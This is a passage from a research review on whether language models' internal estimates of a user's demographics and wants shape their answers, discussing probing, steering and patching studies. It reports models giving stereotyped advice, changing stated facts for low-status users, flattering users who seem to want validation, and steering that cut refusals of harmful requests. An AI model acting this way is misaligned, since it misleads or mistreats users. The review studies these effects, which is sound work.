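Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did study advice, but they changed the prompt instead of the model's activity. They had a user ask which of two occupations would suit them, using 200 pairs in which one job was stereotypically associated with men and the other with women. The system prompt included a note, in the style of ChatGPT's memories of its users, naming a sport that the user practices. They chose the sports by the gender that their probes associated with each one.

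According to the paper's text, GPT-5 recommended the male-stereotyped job to users with a male-associated sport 82.7 percent of the time and to users with a female-associated sport 62.5 percent of the time. But the chart's caption describes these percentages as "stereotypical" recommendations, which could mean that users with a female-associated sport got the female-stereotyped job 62.5 percent of the time. In that case, the gap between the two groups in male-stereotyped recommendations would be about 45 percentage points instead of 20.

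When users stated their gender, as in "As a man, should I try being a doctor or a nurse?", GPT-5 refused over 98 percent of the requests and asked for more context. GPT-OSS answered, and the corresponding figures were 68.1 percent for men and 61.8 percent for women. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that a stated gender and a sport produce equivalent stereotyping, but the figures in their text for stated gender and for sport come from different models.

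GPT-5's refusals show that a test that mentions gender explicitly can miss differences in the advice users receive, but not that GPT-5 inferred the user's gender from the sport and based its advice on that. The request was to answer only with the job suited to the user, and the sport was the only personal fact available. A model might reasonably recommend a more physical job to someone who boxes, for example, without estimating their gender. This would be a bypass, and the researchers could not rule it out in GPT-5 because outsiders can't read or edit its internal activity.

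The sports suggestions are harder to explain this way. GPT-OSS received only a first name and an open request for a sport to try. It suggested dance, hip-hop and Zumba twice as often for female-sounding names, and jiu-jitsu, taekwondo and powerlifting more than twice as often for male-sounding ones. A first name is little help in choosing a sport for someone, except as a clue to their gender or background. But the name might affect the suggestion through a separate copy of the gender estimate or direct associations between names and sports.

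Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a gender direction in GPT-OSS and could have steered along it while asking the model for a sport or a career. They did not, so their claim that these representations actively shape career recommendations goes further than their evidence. Even if steering changes a model's guesses about a user, it may not change its advice. For example, *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) found that removing a gender direction made models' internal activity less sensitive to gender but did not make their recommendations to men and women more alike.

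### When predictions leave information unused

A model may hold information about a user that it doesn't reveal when asked directly. Choi and colleagues tested this on PRISM, a dataset of real conversations with people who had self-reported their demographics. For Llama 3.1 8B, the decoder identified the user's gender correctly 61 percent of the time, and the model itself did so 56 percent of the time when asked. For the 70B version, the decoder was right 47 percent of the time, while the model was right 26 percent of the time when asked an open question and 6 percent when given multiple choice. Since 47 percent is poor for an attribute with two common values, the larger model's result mostly shows how badly direct questions worked. On a smaller scale, the forum post *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* reports that Llama 3.2-3B encodes a user's age but is poor at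 stating it.

Researchers need an independent record for comparison to show that a model leaves accurate information unused. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) uses opinion surveys by the Pew Research Center. The study covers 169 demographic groups, each defined by two attributes, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. It tests the base version of Mistral-7B, which was not trained as a chat assistant. Each prompt describes a survey respondent, and the model predicts that respondent's answers. Because these are simulated respondents and not the person the model is talking to, the study is only indirect evidence about user representations.

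Robbani first measured how far apart the groups are in their real opinions. Suppose that 60 percent of one group agree with a statement, 20 percent are neutral and 20 percent disagree, while in another group the figures are 40, 20 and 40. To turn the first group's answers into the second's, one would have to move 20 percent of respondents by two steps on the scale, which gives a distance of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. This measure is the Wasserstein distance, $W$. The distance between groups $i$ and $j$ is its average over the set $Q_{ij}$ of up to 300 questions that both groups answered:

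$$D_{ij} = \frac{1}{|Q_{ij}|} \sum_{q \in Q_{ij}} W(p_i^{(q)}, p_j^{(q)})$$

Here $p_i^{(q)}$ is the distribution of group $i$'s answers to question $q$. Robbani then gave the model a prompt describing each group and recorded the model's activity at one place in the network as a vector. The distance between two groups inside the model is measured by the angle between their vectors. The match with the survey is the rank correlation between the two lists of distances, which is high if the groups that disagree most in the surveys are also the farthest apart inside the model.

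Robbani calculated this match at 1,089 places, most of them attention heads, the units that together produce the attention term in each layer. Searching this many places will produce some good matches by luck. When Robbani shuffled the group labels, the best of the 1,024 heads could still reach a correlation of roughly 0.34 to 0.46. Robbani therefore reported correlations from data not used to choose the head. These correlations reach about 0.6 for groups defined by age and party or by education and income, but only 0.2 to 0.3 for race and religion. One head in layer 11 matched the surveys to some extent for all six pairs of attributes. Similar wording in the prompts explained part of the match, but in five of the six cases a clear correlation remained after Robbani controlled for it.

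So the model's internal arrangement of groups partly reflects how their opinions differ, but its predictions barely do. Robbani replaced the whole identity in the prompt and measured how much closer the predicted answers came to the new group's real ones. On average, the swap reduced the distance by about 0.004, less than 2 percent of the total error of about 0.37. In one example, adults under 30 and those aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 percentage points in the survey, but swapping the age group moved the prediction by only 1.7 points. With a different set of questions, the average effect was 3.2 percent of the error, and it was 3.9 percent in a version of Mistral trained to follow instructions.

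Robbani also used activation patching to test whether the model's predictions depend on its internal activity at the words that state the identity. For each pair of attributes, the experiment used 12 pairs of groups and 20 questions on which they strongly disagreed. Robbani replaced the output of all 32 attention heads in layer 11 at the identity words with their output for the other group, then checked whether the predicted answers moved toward that group's real answers.

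| Attributes defining the groups | Match with survey | Effect of full identity swap, as share of error | p-value for patching layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.63 | 2.6% | 0.022 |
| Education and income | 0.58 | 1.0% | 0.23 |
| Religion and party | 0.52 | 1.6% | 0.15 |
| Race and party | 0.52 | 3.6% | 0.11 |
| Race and ideology | 0.30 | 9.2% | 0.002 |
| Race and religion | 0.21 | 1.2% | 0.27 |

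The clearest causal effect was for race and ideology, and it is the only result in the table that remains significant after correction for the number of tests. For this pair, the model's arrangement of groups matches the surveys rather poorly. A full identity swap had a small effect, and patching recovered 42 percent of it. When Robbani searched all 32 layers and corrected for the search, no pair of attributes showed a significant effect, so the finding depends on having chosen layer 11 beforehand.

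Patching may have failed for race and religion because there was so little effect to detect. That doesn't explain the failure for education and income. On the questions used for patching, a full swap had a larger effect for those groups than for any others, yet patching layer 11 had no reliable effect. Patching one layer could also miss information that the model stores in several. Six pairs of attributes are too few to estimate how causal use relates to accuracy. Although Robbani found similar internal arrangements in three related models from another family, the patching experiments used only Mistral-7B.

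The model might also lose the accurate arrangement before it answers. Robbani measured the match with prompts that described a group but asked no opinion question. When the prompt included a question, the match fell for five of the six pairs of attributes. For education and income, it fell from 0.67 to 0.10. Some of the unused information may therefore not be available in the same form when the model makes its prediction.

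Robbani also trained a probe to predict survey answers from the model's activity. Its predictions were 21 to 31 percent closer to the real answers than the model's own, but two other results make it doubtful that the model encodes each group's opinions and doesn't express them in its answers. For age and party, the average error was 0.300 for the model's answers and 0.211 for the probe, but only 0.133 for a simple baseline that averaged the other groups' real answers to the same question. Also, neither the probe nor the model could reliably rank the groups by how much they agreed with a given statement. The correlation with the real order was at most 0.07 for the probe and 0.11 for the model, although a correlation above 0.8 was possible even with the noise in the survey.

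The probe's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from predicting how people in general answer a question. The probe may have learned some of this from its training data, which included other groups' real answers to the same questions. Better evidence that the model leaves information about groups unused is that it arranges the groups fairly accurately, yet swapping one for another has only a tiny effect.

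That effect might be larger if the models were asked differently. Robbani took the model's predictions from the probabilities of the answer letters. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared that method with asking models to write the percentage of a group that would choose each option. Across three larger models and questions from the World Values Survey, the two methods disagreed about the most likely answer 37 percent of the time. The written percentages were closer to the real spread of opinion, and Liu and colleagues call them the model's knowledge.

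That label is too favorable, because the written percentages tend to be spread evenly across the options and so score well whenever a population's answers are divided. When the researchers named no group, one model's percentages matched Mongolians' answers better than those of all but one of the other 65 countries and regions. The model had seen almost no Mongolian text, but Mongolians' answers happened to be spread almost evenly. The two methods were about equally good at picking a group's most common answer.

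Despite these problems, the Mistral results suggest that a model can contain accurate information about groups of people and make little use of it when predicting their answers. So if editing a user's inferred wealth doesn't change the salary advice, that doesn't necessarily mean the model treats advice differently from predictions, because the same edit might also have failed to change its prediction of her income.

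## Does changing inferred age, gender, education or status change how the user is answered?

Steering a chatbot along a direction for a user's age, gender, education or social status can change how it answers them. This line of work began with *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024). In one example, a user asked Llama-2-Chat 13B about travel to Hawaii. When the researchers steered the model toward low socio-economic status, it said there were no direct flights. Whether a direct flight exists doesn't depend on the user's income, so steering changed what the model presented as fact, not just what it suggested.

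### The TalkTuner study

The TalkTuner dashboard displays a chatbot's estimates of who its user is and lets the user change them. The researchers read these estimates from inside the model because language models often give convincing but false explanations of their own answers. The dashboard is only useful if the estimates affect the answers, so the researchers also had to test whether they do.

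Few real conversations come with reliable information about the user, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users with a given attribute. This produced between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations for each of four attributes: age (child, adolescent, adult, older adult), gender (female, male), education (some schooling, high school, college or more) and socio-economic status (lower, middle, upper). They trained linear probes on the model's residual stream to tell the categories apart.

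To steer the model toward a category, they added the probe's direction for it, multiplied by 8, at ten of the model's 40 layers:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + 8\,v_\ell, \qquad \ell = 20, 21, \dots, 29$$

Because each layer adds to the stream, the ten pushes accumulate. If every $v_\ell$ has length 1, the pushes add up to a vector of length 80 when they all point the same way, and $8\sqrt{10}$, or about 25, when they are all perpendicular to one another. A user's own words may move the activity much less than that, so the experiment tests what the model can be made to do, not how strongly it reacts to a typical cue.

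The researchers steered the model while it answered 30 questions for each attribute. They counted an edit as successful if GPT-4 could match the answer to the attribute they had steered toward.

### Reading probes and control probes

The researchers trained two sets of probes on the model's activity at different points. For the reading probes, they added a prompt that makes the model state the user's attribute, and used the activity at that point. For the control probes, they used the activity at the last token of the user's own message, just before the model begins its reply.

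| | Reading probes | Control probes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for age | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy for gender | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy for education | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Accuracy for socio-economic status | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Steering success, lowest to highest attribute | 0.80 to 0.93 | 0.93 to 1.00 |

The reading probes were 2 or 3 percentage points more accurate for every attribute but worse for steering. The control probes' lowest success rate equaled the reading probes' highest, so the control probes steered at least as well on every attribute.

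One direction is better for finding out what the model would say about the user, and another is better for changing how it answers her. This could be read as a small dissociation, because separate copies of the user representation would produce the same pattern.

The evidence for that is weak. Each success rate comes from 30 questions, so 0.80 means 24 successes and 0.93 means 28. If the two kinds of probe were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The reading probes also changed the answers in at least 24 of 30 cases, so the direction for stating an attribute often affects the answer too.

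Two probes can also learn different directions for a single estimate. For roughly bell-shaped data, the best linear probe has the weights

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

where $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ is the difference between the average activity for the two categories and $\Sigma$ describes how much the activity varies within a category. Suppose there are only two dimensions, and the difference in averages is $(1, 1)$ in both places. At the end of the user's message, the activity varies equally along both dimensions, with a variance of 1, so the control probe's weights are $(1, 1)$. Where the model states the attribute, the second dimension has a variance of 4, and the reading probe's weights are $(1, 0.25)$. Steering with the reading probe then moves the activity along the true difference only 86 percent as far as an equally large push with the control probe. The reading probe steers worse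 even though the model has just one estimate. This is the same problem that Sadeghi and Becker found with directions for truthfulness and sentiment.

The researchers trained the control probes on activity from just before the reply, which gives these probes another advantage in steering it. They trained the reading probes on activity from the middle of a sentence about the user, where the surrounding activity is different.

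The steering scores in the table also measure only the model's answers. If the model used separate representations to predict things about users and to decide how to treat them, we would expect the reading direction to be better at changing what it states about the user and the control direction to be better at changing how it answers. Testing this would also require measuring how much steering with each direction changes those statements, which a probe's accuracy doesn't show.

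### What GPT-4 was judging

A success rate of 1.00 means that GPT-4 matched every answer to the intended attribute, but it doesn't measure how much the answers changed. If one edit raised a recommended salary from \$80,000 to \$82,000 and another raised it to \$100,000, a judge who saw the figures side by side could identify the high-status answer both times. Researchers have since steered salary advice in small models, which lets them measure the size of a change directly.

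The score also does not separate harmful changes from helpful ones. Explaining photosynthesis to a child in short sentences and hiding direct flights from a poor traveler would each count as one success. Yan and colleagues similarly point out that suppressing a film recommendation model's response to a child's age could remove age-appropriate suggestions along with the stereotypes.

The success rates also don't separate changes in what the model predicts about the user from changes in how it treats them, because an answer can reveal the intended attribute by stating it. If the steered model wrote "since you're on a tight budget" and then gave the advice it would have given anyone, GPT-4 could match the answer to low status even though only the prediction had changed. The flight example shows that some of the changes were in treatment.

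GPT-4 also has to rely on its own assumptions about what suits a man, a woman or an upper-class user. And a high success rate on questions about clothes or travel would be weak evidence about arithmetic or medical advice, where a good answer may be the same for nearly everyone.

### Could the probes have learned the wording?

The probes' high accuracy is much less impressive because a simpler method did about as well or better. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a linear classifier on counts of the words and letter sequences in the same synthetic conversations, without using a language model. Its accuracy was 0.98 for age, 0.92 for gender, 0.97 for education and 0.96 for socio-economic status. The four reading probes scored within the margin of error of these figures, and the four control probes scored below them.

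Garg calls this baseline the floor and proposes to report how much of the remaining distance a probe covers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The ceiling is the best accuracy the full conversation allows, which Garg sets to 1 here. With floors this high, the gap between floor and ceiling is only 0.02 to 0.08, so differences of a few points make the values vary widely, from 0.27 for the gender reading probe to −1.17 for the education control probe. Garg sensibly ignores these values and compares the raw accuracies.

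The classifier did about as well when given only the user's messages, so the role-played users' own words were enough to reveal their attributes. Part of what it relied on was the style of the model that played them. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations from GPT-3.5 and tested it on those from Llama-2-Chat, accuracy fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for status.

Garg concludes that the published accuracies don't show whether the model represents its user. That is right, because the conversations were meant to reveal the attribute, and a model that does represent the user would produce the same scores. The steering results, which Garg did not test, are better evidence because steering changed what Llama said about flights, which a classifier that counts words can't do.

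But the finding raises doubts about what the steering directions represent. A direction that separates conversations with children from conversations with adults may partly encode childish writing. Steering the model along it could produce simpler answers just because simple questions tend to get simple replies. Writing style doesn't explain the missing direct flights well, but the role-played poor users may have talked about money a lot. The "low status" direction could then partly represent cheapness in general, which would push the model toward inconvenient flights without any estimate of who is traveling.

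### More models, and prices that rise with status

In 2025, the same group extended the work to several open models in *What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues). They describe the design as a causal mediation analysis with two steps. They first used probes to measure how a user's attributes affect the model's internal activity, then measured how editing that activity affects the model's answers to 120 requests. They originally included non-binary users but dropped the category, partly because the synthetic conversations and the resulting probes conflated non-binary gender with sexual orientation.

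In the first step, they also deleted single words from the user's message and recorded how much the probe's reading changed. This shows which words the reading depends on, and can reveal when a "status" probe is mostly reacting to a word like "cheap".

In the second step, they found that editing the representation had the same effect on the answers as stating the attribute in the prompt. They report that the representation was causal in every model they tested. Their comparison is more informative than the success rates in the TalkTuner study because it compares the steered answers with the model's answers to a user who has said she is poor. If steering only damaged the model, or pushed it into a state that no conversation produces, the two sets of answers would probably differ.

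But confirming both steps separately doesn't show how much of a cue's effect passes through the representation. Suppose that mentioning a discount store moves the status reading by 1 unit and lowers the price of a recommended laptop by \$100, while steering by 80 units lowers the price by \$400. If the effect of steering is proportional to its strength, 1 unit accounts for only \$5 of the \$100, and the other \$95 must come from something else. To measure that share, researchers would have to set the representation to the value that the cue produces, as in patching. The match with a stated attribute doesn't show the share either, because a user who says "I have a low income" gives the model a reason to suggest cheaper things, unlike a user who mentions a store.

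The most useful result is about prices. As Chen and colleagues gradually increased the model's representation of the user's socio-economic status, the prices of the items it suggested changed in small steps. Suggested prices are clearly part of how the model treats the user, and they can be measured in money without GPT-4 as a judge. A gradual change is also harder to attribute to a broken model than a single jump at one high strength. But the result can't rule out that the direction represents expensive things rather than the user's status, because such a direction would move prices in the same way.

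Evidence from Chen and colleagues supports the claim that linear directions related to age, gender, education and status can control the style and content of answers in several open models. They also suggest that the "User Model" is a basic mechanism of implicit social cognition that shapes what chatbots do, but this broader claim goes beyond their evidence.

They also tested their probes on comments by real Reddit users. Without further training, the probes identified the writers' self-reported gender with 89.5 percent accuracy. So, at least for gender, the probes had learned more than patterns specific to role-playing chatbots. A comparison with a simple word count on the same comments would help.

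Other results suggest that ordinary chats reveal less. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), the reasoning model Kimi K2.6 guessed users' demographics. On a scale where 100 is perfect, it scored 58.6 for gender and 70.4 for English proficiency, compared with 49.8 and 58.9 for always guessing the most common answer. For age, education and marital status, it did no better than that baseline. These scores measure a model's stated guesses rather than probes' predictions, so they aren't directly comparable with the Reddit figure. But Holmov and colleagues' probes also had trouble with real chats when their training examples contained only explicit cues. A representation that strongly affects answers when researchers edit it may therefore have little effect in many real conversations, because they give the model too little information about the user.

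### Taking a cue's effect away

Steering tests whether a direction is enough to change an answer. Yan and colleagues tested whether the model's treatment of a user depends on a direction that the user's own words produced.

GPT-4o wrote 50 sets of matched conversations, with and without hints about the user's race, gender or age, leading up to a request for five films. Hints that the user was Black changed the recommendations of all five models tested, as did hints that the user was a child, but hints that the user was White changed none. The researchers then subtracted the model's activity in each neutral conversation from its activity in the matching conversation with hints, at the layers where patching had the most effect. In the conditions where behavior changed most, larger internal differences went with larger changes in the films' plots or in the share of stereotyped films, with correlations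 as high as 0.87.

In three of the models, they averaged these differences into one direction per attribute and ablated it in conversations that hinted at two attributes. When the conversation hinted at race and age, ablating the race direction in Qwen3-8B reduced the share of films that fit a racial stereotype by 0.128, or about two films across three lists of five. Ablating a random direction changed the share by 0.001. In Mistral-7B, ablating the gender direction reduced the share of gender-stereotyped films by 0.169 and barely changed the share of race-stereotyped films.

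These are the clearest of 18 combinations of model, attribute pair and target. The share of stereotyped films fell reliably in seven of the 18. The figures for Qwen also come from an ablation strength of 5, which multiplies the projection by −4. That is closer to steering the model hard toward the opposite of the cue than to removing the cue. The reduction in stereotyped films grew steadily with ablation strength, as expected if the direction matters, but the large effects don't measure how much stereotyping the direction normally causes.

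Yan and colleagues don't claim that the model first infers the user's identity and then picks the films. A conversation that mentions Kwanzaa differs from a neutral one in both its topic and what it implies about the user, and the direction obtained by subtracting one from the other keeps both differences. The results would be the same if the topic affected the choice of films directly, without any inference about identity. The TalkTuner directions have an advantage for this question because they come from thousands of conversations on varied subjects that share only the user's attribute.

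Real users have several attributes at once, and the effects of these attributes on the answers don't simply add up. When a conversation hinted at both race and gender, the difference in Llama-3-8B's internal representation was close to the sum of the differences for each alone, with average weights of 0.84 and 0.80, where exact addition would give 1 and 1. But the shift in recommended films was 28 to 38 percent smaller than the sum of the separate shifts, depending on the model. One attribute could also change the effect of another. In Llama, hinting that the user was Black instead of White raised the share of race-stereotyped films by 0.26 if the user also seemed female, but by only 0.10 if the user seemed male. An experiment that steers one attribute at a time, as the TalkTuner study did, would not detect these interactions.

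### Refusals

Some kinds of treatment may not depend on demographic attributes. Holmov and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B harmful requests, and it refused 98 percent of them. When they steered the model toward seeing the user's intent as benign, it refused 62 percent of the same requests. Steering the inferred gender from female to male had about the same effect as adding a random vector of the same size.

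This comparison is useful because gender steering did change what the same model predicted about its users. The refusal rate could fall, as the result for intent shows, but it had almost no room to rise. Holmov and colleagues also report only one direction of change for gender.

The result for intent is hard to interpret because the direction for benign intent was almost the same as the directions for trust in AI, a friendly interaction style and a high tolerance for errors (average cosine similarity 0.91, where 1 means identical). Holmov and colleagues suggest that the model uses this shared axis to classify users. But the axis may also encode how harmful the conversation seems as a whole. In that case, steering along it would make the request itself seem less harmful, and refusals would fall even if the model had no separate estimate of the user.

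In examples of open-ended answers, lowering a user's inferred income makes travel suggestions cheaper, and another demographic edit changes a film recommendation. These examples fit the TalkTuner results but don't show how often such changes occur.

### Inferred programming skill

A smaller experiment from January 2026, inspired by the TalkTuner work, found that steering changed how a model explained something but not what it chose to explain. The researcher had ChatGPT write 400 requests for help with Python, half as a novice would and half as an expert would, and trained probes on the activity of Gemma 2 9B to tell them apart. The probe at layer 16 classified 88.3 percent of the test requests correctly. On a set of 20 requests, the probe classified all of them correctly, while the model classified 16 correctly when asked.

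The main test used the chat version of Gemma. An opening message established that the user was a novice. The user then named two ways of speeding up matrix multiplication, a simple one called tiling and a harder one that rearranges how the program reads memory, and asked for help with one of them. Steering toward "expert" made the reply less wordy, and one steered reply ended with a reference to Strassen's algorithm, an advanced method that the unsteered reply didn't mention. But the model still taught tiling rather than the harder method at every steering strength the researcher tried, from 10 to 310.

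The lesson probably stayed the same because the steering changed neither the model's prediction that the user was a beginner nor the instruction in the opening message. This is a simpler explanation than gated use, in which the estimate of the user's skill affects the wording but not the choice of lesson. Even at strength 310, the reply said that tiling is more approachable for beginners, so the model was still describing the user as a beginner. The steering also acted only on the last token, so later layers could still attend to the opening message. In the novice version, that message told the model to treat the user as a beginner for the rest of the conversation. A model that follows this instruction will teach the simpler method whatever it has inferred about her skill.

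There is also reason to doubt that the probe measured the user's skill. The researcher trained it on the base version of Gemma and on single messages, and it classified a string of punctuation as an expert's writing with complete confidence. In another test, the user sent four messages that the probe rated as increasingly sophisticated, and the researcher asked the model after each one how skilled the user was. It kept answering "novice". When allowed more than one word, it said at the end that the user was moving beyond that level but still called her a novice. The probe could switch from novice to expert after a single follow-up message. It may have been measuring how technical the latest message was, while the model's answer reflected the whole conversation. If so, steering along the probe's direction would affect a reply's vocabulary and length, and its failure to change the lesson is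 weak evidence about whether the model's estimate of the user's skill normally determines what it teaches.

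## When one intervention is scored on both, do prediction and treatment move together?

Prediction and treatment often move together, but not reliably. When researchers steer a model toward a user's stated identity, its guesses about the user and its answers to them usually both shift toward that identity. Other interventions have changed only one outcome, and in a few cases the two moved in opposite directions. Few experiments measure both outcomes, and some of those score the answers in a way that reveals little about how the model treats the user.

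### One set of conversations, four measures

Neplenbroek and colleagues built 14,000 conversations from templates and ran them on three open models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B). The simulated user introduces herself, then sends six messages asking for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or her friends' jokes about her character. For these messages, they collected 404 items that people associate with particular groups, such as miso soup with Asian people and beer with men. They could vary whether the user states an identity separately from whether her topics fit a stereotype.

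They measured four things at several points in each conversation:

- A probe reads the user's group, with an extra category for "no information".
- Surprisal shows which group label the model considers most likely to complete a sentence about the user. It is the negative logarithm of the label's probability, $-\log p$, so the most likely label has the lowest surprisal.
- A direct question asks the model for the attribute.
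- Five indirect requests per attribute ask for something that could depend on it, such as a story about the user at a festival from her culture.

An answer to either kind of question counted toward a group only if it named that group and no other.

In Gemma, the probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8 percent of conversations in which a user who had stated no identity discussed stereotypically Asian topics, compared with 7.4 percent when the topics were neutral. But when users asked directly, no model named the stereotyped group in more than 2 percent of its answers, whichever group it was.

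The indirect requests produced a different ranking of the models from the probe. These are the results for users who discussed stereotypically Asian topics without stating an identity:

| | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe reads "Asian" | 98.8% | 24.6% |
| "Asian" is the most likely label | 98.4% | 0.8% |
| Direct answers that name only this group | 0% | 0% |
| Indirect answers that name only this group | 0.3% | 25.7% |

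The stereotype seems to affect Gemma far more than Llama judging by the internal measures, but less than Llama by the models' answers.

Gemma's results look like gated use, since the model has a strong estimate that hardly appears in its answers. But the researchers counted only explicit mentions of a group, so they missed other conversations in which Gemma sent an Asian user to a Lunar New Year festival without mentioning that she was Asian. Llama's results look more like bypass. After a conversation about Asian food and hobbies, Llama set the festival story among Korean street food and K-pop. It could have taken these from the conversation's topics without first estimating the user's race. Llama's figure of 0.8 percent is also hard to interpret, because surprisal records only which label is most likely. If another label starts out far more likely than "Asian", then "Asian" could become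 much more likely without overtaking it.

Three of the five indirect requests about gender also aren't very indirect, because they concern the user's pronouns and the model has to guess her gender to answer. The requests about socio-economic status are closer to real requests for advice, such as whether to rent or buy a home and which phone to get. But the answers almost never name an income group, so their score stays near zero whatever the model recommends. Llama offered "high-end options" to high-income users and "budget-friendly" ones to low-income users, but neither counted toward the score. The score therefore mainly measures whether the model names a group, which is closer to prediction than to treatment.

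### Steering toward the stated identity

In another set of conversations, the user's stated identity conflicts with the topics, as with the man who talked about clothing design. The researchers used the weights of their probes to steer the models toward the stated identity while taking the measurements. The changes below are from these conversations.

| Model | Stated identity | Stereotype in the topics | Stated group is the most likely label | Direct answers name it | Indirect answers name it |
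|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Male | Female | 51.2% → 100% | 7.2% → 10.4% | 46.4% → 81.4% |
| OLMo | Asian | Black | 18.0% → 100% | 0.4% → 96.8% | 37.9% → 98.9% |
| Llama | Non-binary | Female | 26.4% → 55.2% | 0% → 0% | 69.1% → 61.5% |
| Llama | Hispanic | Asian | 99.6% → 100% | 54.8% → 37.6% | 87.2% → 78.5% |
| Gemma | High income | Low income | 79.2% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

For male users in Gemma and Asian users in OLMo, the most likely label and the indirect answers move together, as they usually do. Llama's exceptions may come from the scoring. Llama often replied to Hispanic users partly in Spanish, which the keyword count missed, and it tended to explain "non-binary" by mentioning men and women, which made the answer count as mixed. If steering produced more answers like these, the score would fall even though Llama was treating the user as Hispanic or non-binary. For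 income, the score had no realistic chance of rising.

Shared use fits the usual pattern, but so does a simpler explanation. The researchers trained these probes at the point where the model is about to state the attribute, as the TalkTuner team did with its reading probes, so the resulting direction may partly encode a tendency to produce words for the group. An example from Gemma suggests this. A male user asks for a story about his favorite hobby, and the researchers steer toward "male" at increasing strengths. At the highest strength, the story collapses into repeated phrases about a "son", one of the words that male users called themselves in the probe's training data. Surprisal and the answer counts both depend on such words, so a direction that makes them more likely would raise both scores even if it had no effect on which phone or career the model recommended.

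### Steering toward "no information"

The researchers steered the model toward the probe's "no information" category to keep it from guessing a user's unstated identity from stereotypes. With OLMo and stereotypically male topics, this reduced the share of conversations in which "male" was the most likely label from 95.2 to 52.0 percent. But the share of indirect answers that named only men rose from 26.5 to 32.5 percent.

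This result counts against shared use, because if OLMo used a single estimate of the user's gender for both outcomes, weakening that estimate should have made both less male. A developer trying to reduce stereotyping who checked only the model's most likely label would conclude that the edit had worked, even though users received slightly more answers that assumed they were men.

Bypass can explain why the mentions didn't fall, because the model could still draw on the talk of beer and other stereotypically male topics in the conversation. But it doesn't explain why they rose. If the model has separate copies of its estimate of the user's gender, the edit might have weakened the one it uses for the label and strengthened the one it uses for its answers. Steering may also have made OLMo more likely to fill in the user's pronouns instead of leaving them blank or asking. Mentions of men would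 then rise even though its estimate of the user's gender hadn't shifted toward male.

Neplenbroek and colleagues' full results are more mixed than their conclusion that this kind of steering generally increased mentions of the stereotyped group. They tested 12 groups in each of the three models. The label became less likely while mentions increased in only four of the 36 combinations, and in three of those, at least one of the changes was smaller than 4 percentage points. For Llama and stereotypically Hispanic topics, both outcomes moved the wrong way. The share of conversations in which "Hispanic" was the most likely label rose from 74.8 to 84.8 percent, and indirect mentions rose from 34.3 to 42.0 percent. In Gemma, mentions of men fell from 34.6 to 27.5 percent when the topics were stereotypically male, but the likelihood of the label hardly changed.

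The "no information" direction often failed to weaken the estimate. This may be because the researchers trained the probe to distinguish greetings that state an identity from greetings that don't, such as "Hi, how are you doing?" Adding the signal for a greeting without an identity doesn't necessarily erase an estimate that the model has since formed from other evidence. The OLMo result is a counterexample to the idea that prediction and treatment must move together, but it is only one result, and the other combinations don't show that the two are generally separate.

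### What the model assumes a user wants

A model can also predict what a user wants, which matters more obviously for how to answer her. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, studied whether such predictions lead models to flatter people. They asked models to describe the likely state of mind of someone who had written to them. For questions about personal dilemmas, such as whether the writer was in the wrong in a quarrel, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the descriptions. For ordinary chats, the common phrases were mostly about creative writing.

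These assumptions may be wrong. Cheng and colleagues asked people what they would expect from a reply to various questions. When a question implicitly sought reassurance, 94 percent chose emotional support or reassurance if it was addressed to another person, but 58 percent did if it was addressed to an AI. The models' assumptions matched the expectations people have of each other. A flattering answer might then result from a mistaken prediction about the user, even if the model acts reasonably on its predictions.

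To test for a causal link, the researchers had models score nine assumptions from 0 to 1, such as that the user wants emotional support, is right, or wants information. They trained probes to predict these scores from the internal activity of two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They then steered with the probes' weights and had a language model rate the answers for three kinds of flattery:

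- validation, which means endorsing the user's feelings
- indirectness, which means hedging instead of giving a clear opinion
- framing, which means accepting a doubtful premise in the question

Steering toward assumptions such as "the user is seeking validation" generally increased validation and indirectness. Steering toward "the user wants information" or "the user wants practical help" reduced validation and slightly reduced framing, but had no reliable effect on indirectness. Cheng and colleagues expected steering toward the assumption that the user wants objectivity to reduce flattery, but it made the model's answers more indirect. They suggest that a model trying to be objective gives fewer opinions.

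This is good evidence that the directions affect treatment, and there is also evidence that they respond to the assumption itself. When the researchers added an instruction such as "Assume the user is seeking emotional support" to a prompt, nearly all the probes gave higher readings than when they added the opposite instruction. But in the main steering experiments, the researchers scored only the answers. They didn't ask the steered model what it assumed about the user, so these experiments can't show whether its stated assumption changes along with its flattery.

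The study comes closest to measuring both in a test where models first stated their assumptions and then answered. The more strongly a model assumed that the user wanted emotional support, the more its answer validated her (average rank correlation 0.62). But stating the assumption could itself have influenced the answer, and in some cases it did make the answers more flattering than usual.

Another complication is that many of the probes learned to predict one model's assumptions from another model's activity, such as Gemini's scores from Llama's activity. A direction found this way tracks whatever in the conversation raises Gemini's score for the user wanting support. In Llama, that direction might represent only the presence of emotional language, not an estimate of the user. The most accurate probes used scores from the larger Llama model, even when the activity came from the smaller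 one. Cheng and colleagues suggest that these scores best match how Llama models work internally, but they also found that the smaller model's own scores were poor, so the quality of the scores matters too.

The paper describes the assumptions as mediating flattery, partly because steering them harmed answer quality less than steering flattery directly. In the worst case, steering flattery directly reduced a general measure of answer quality by more than half, while steering an assumption reduced it by about 10 percent. This makes the assumption directions better tools for steering, but it doesn't show how much the assumptions mediate the flattery that ordinary users receive.

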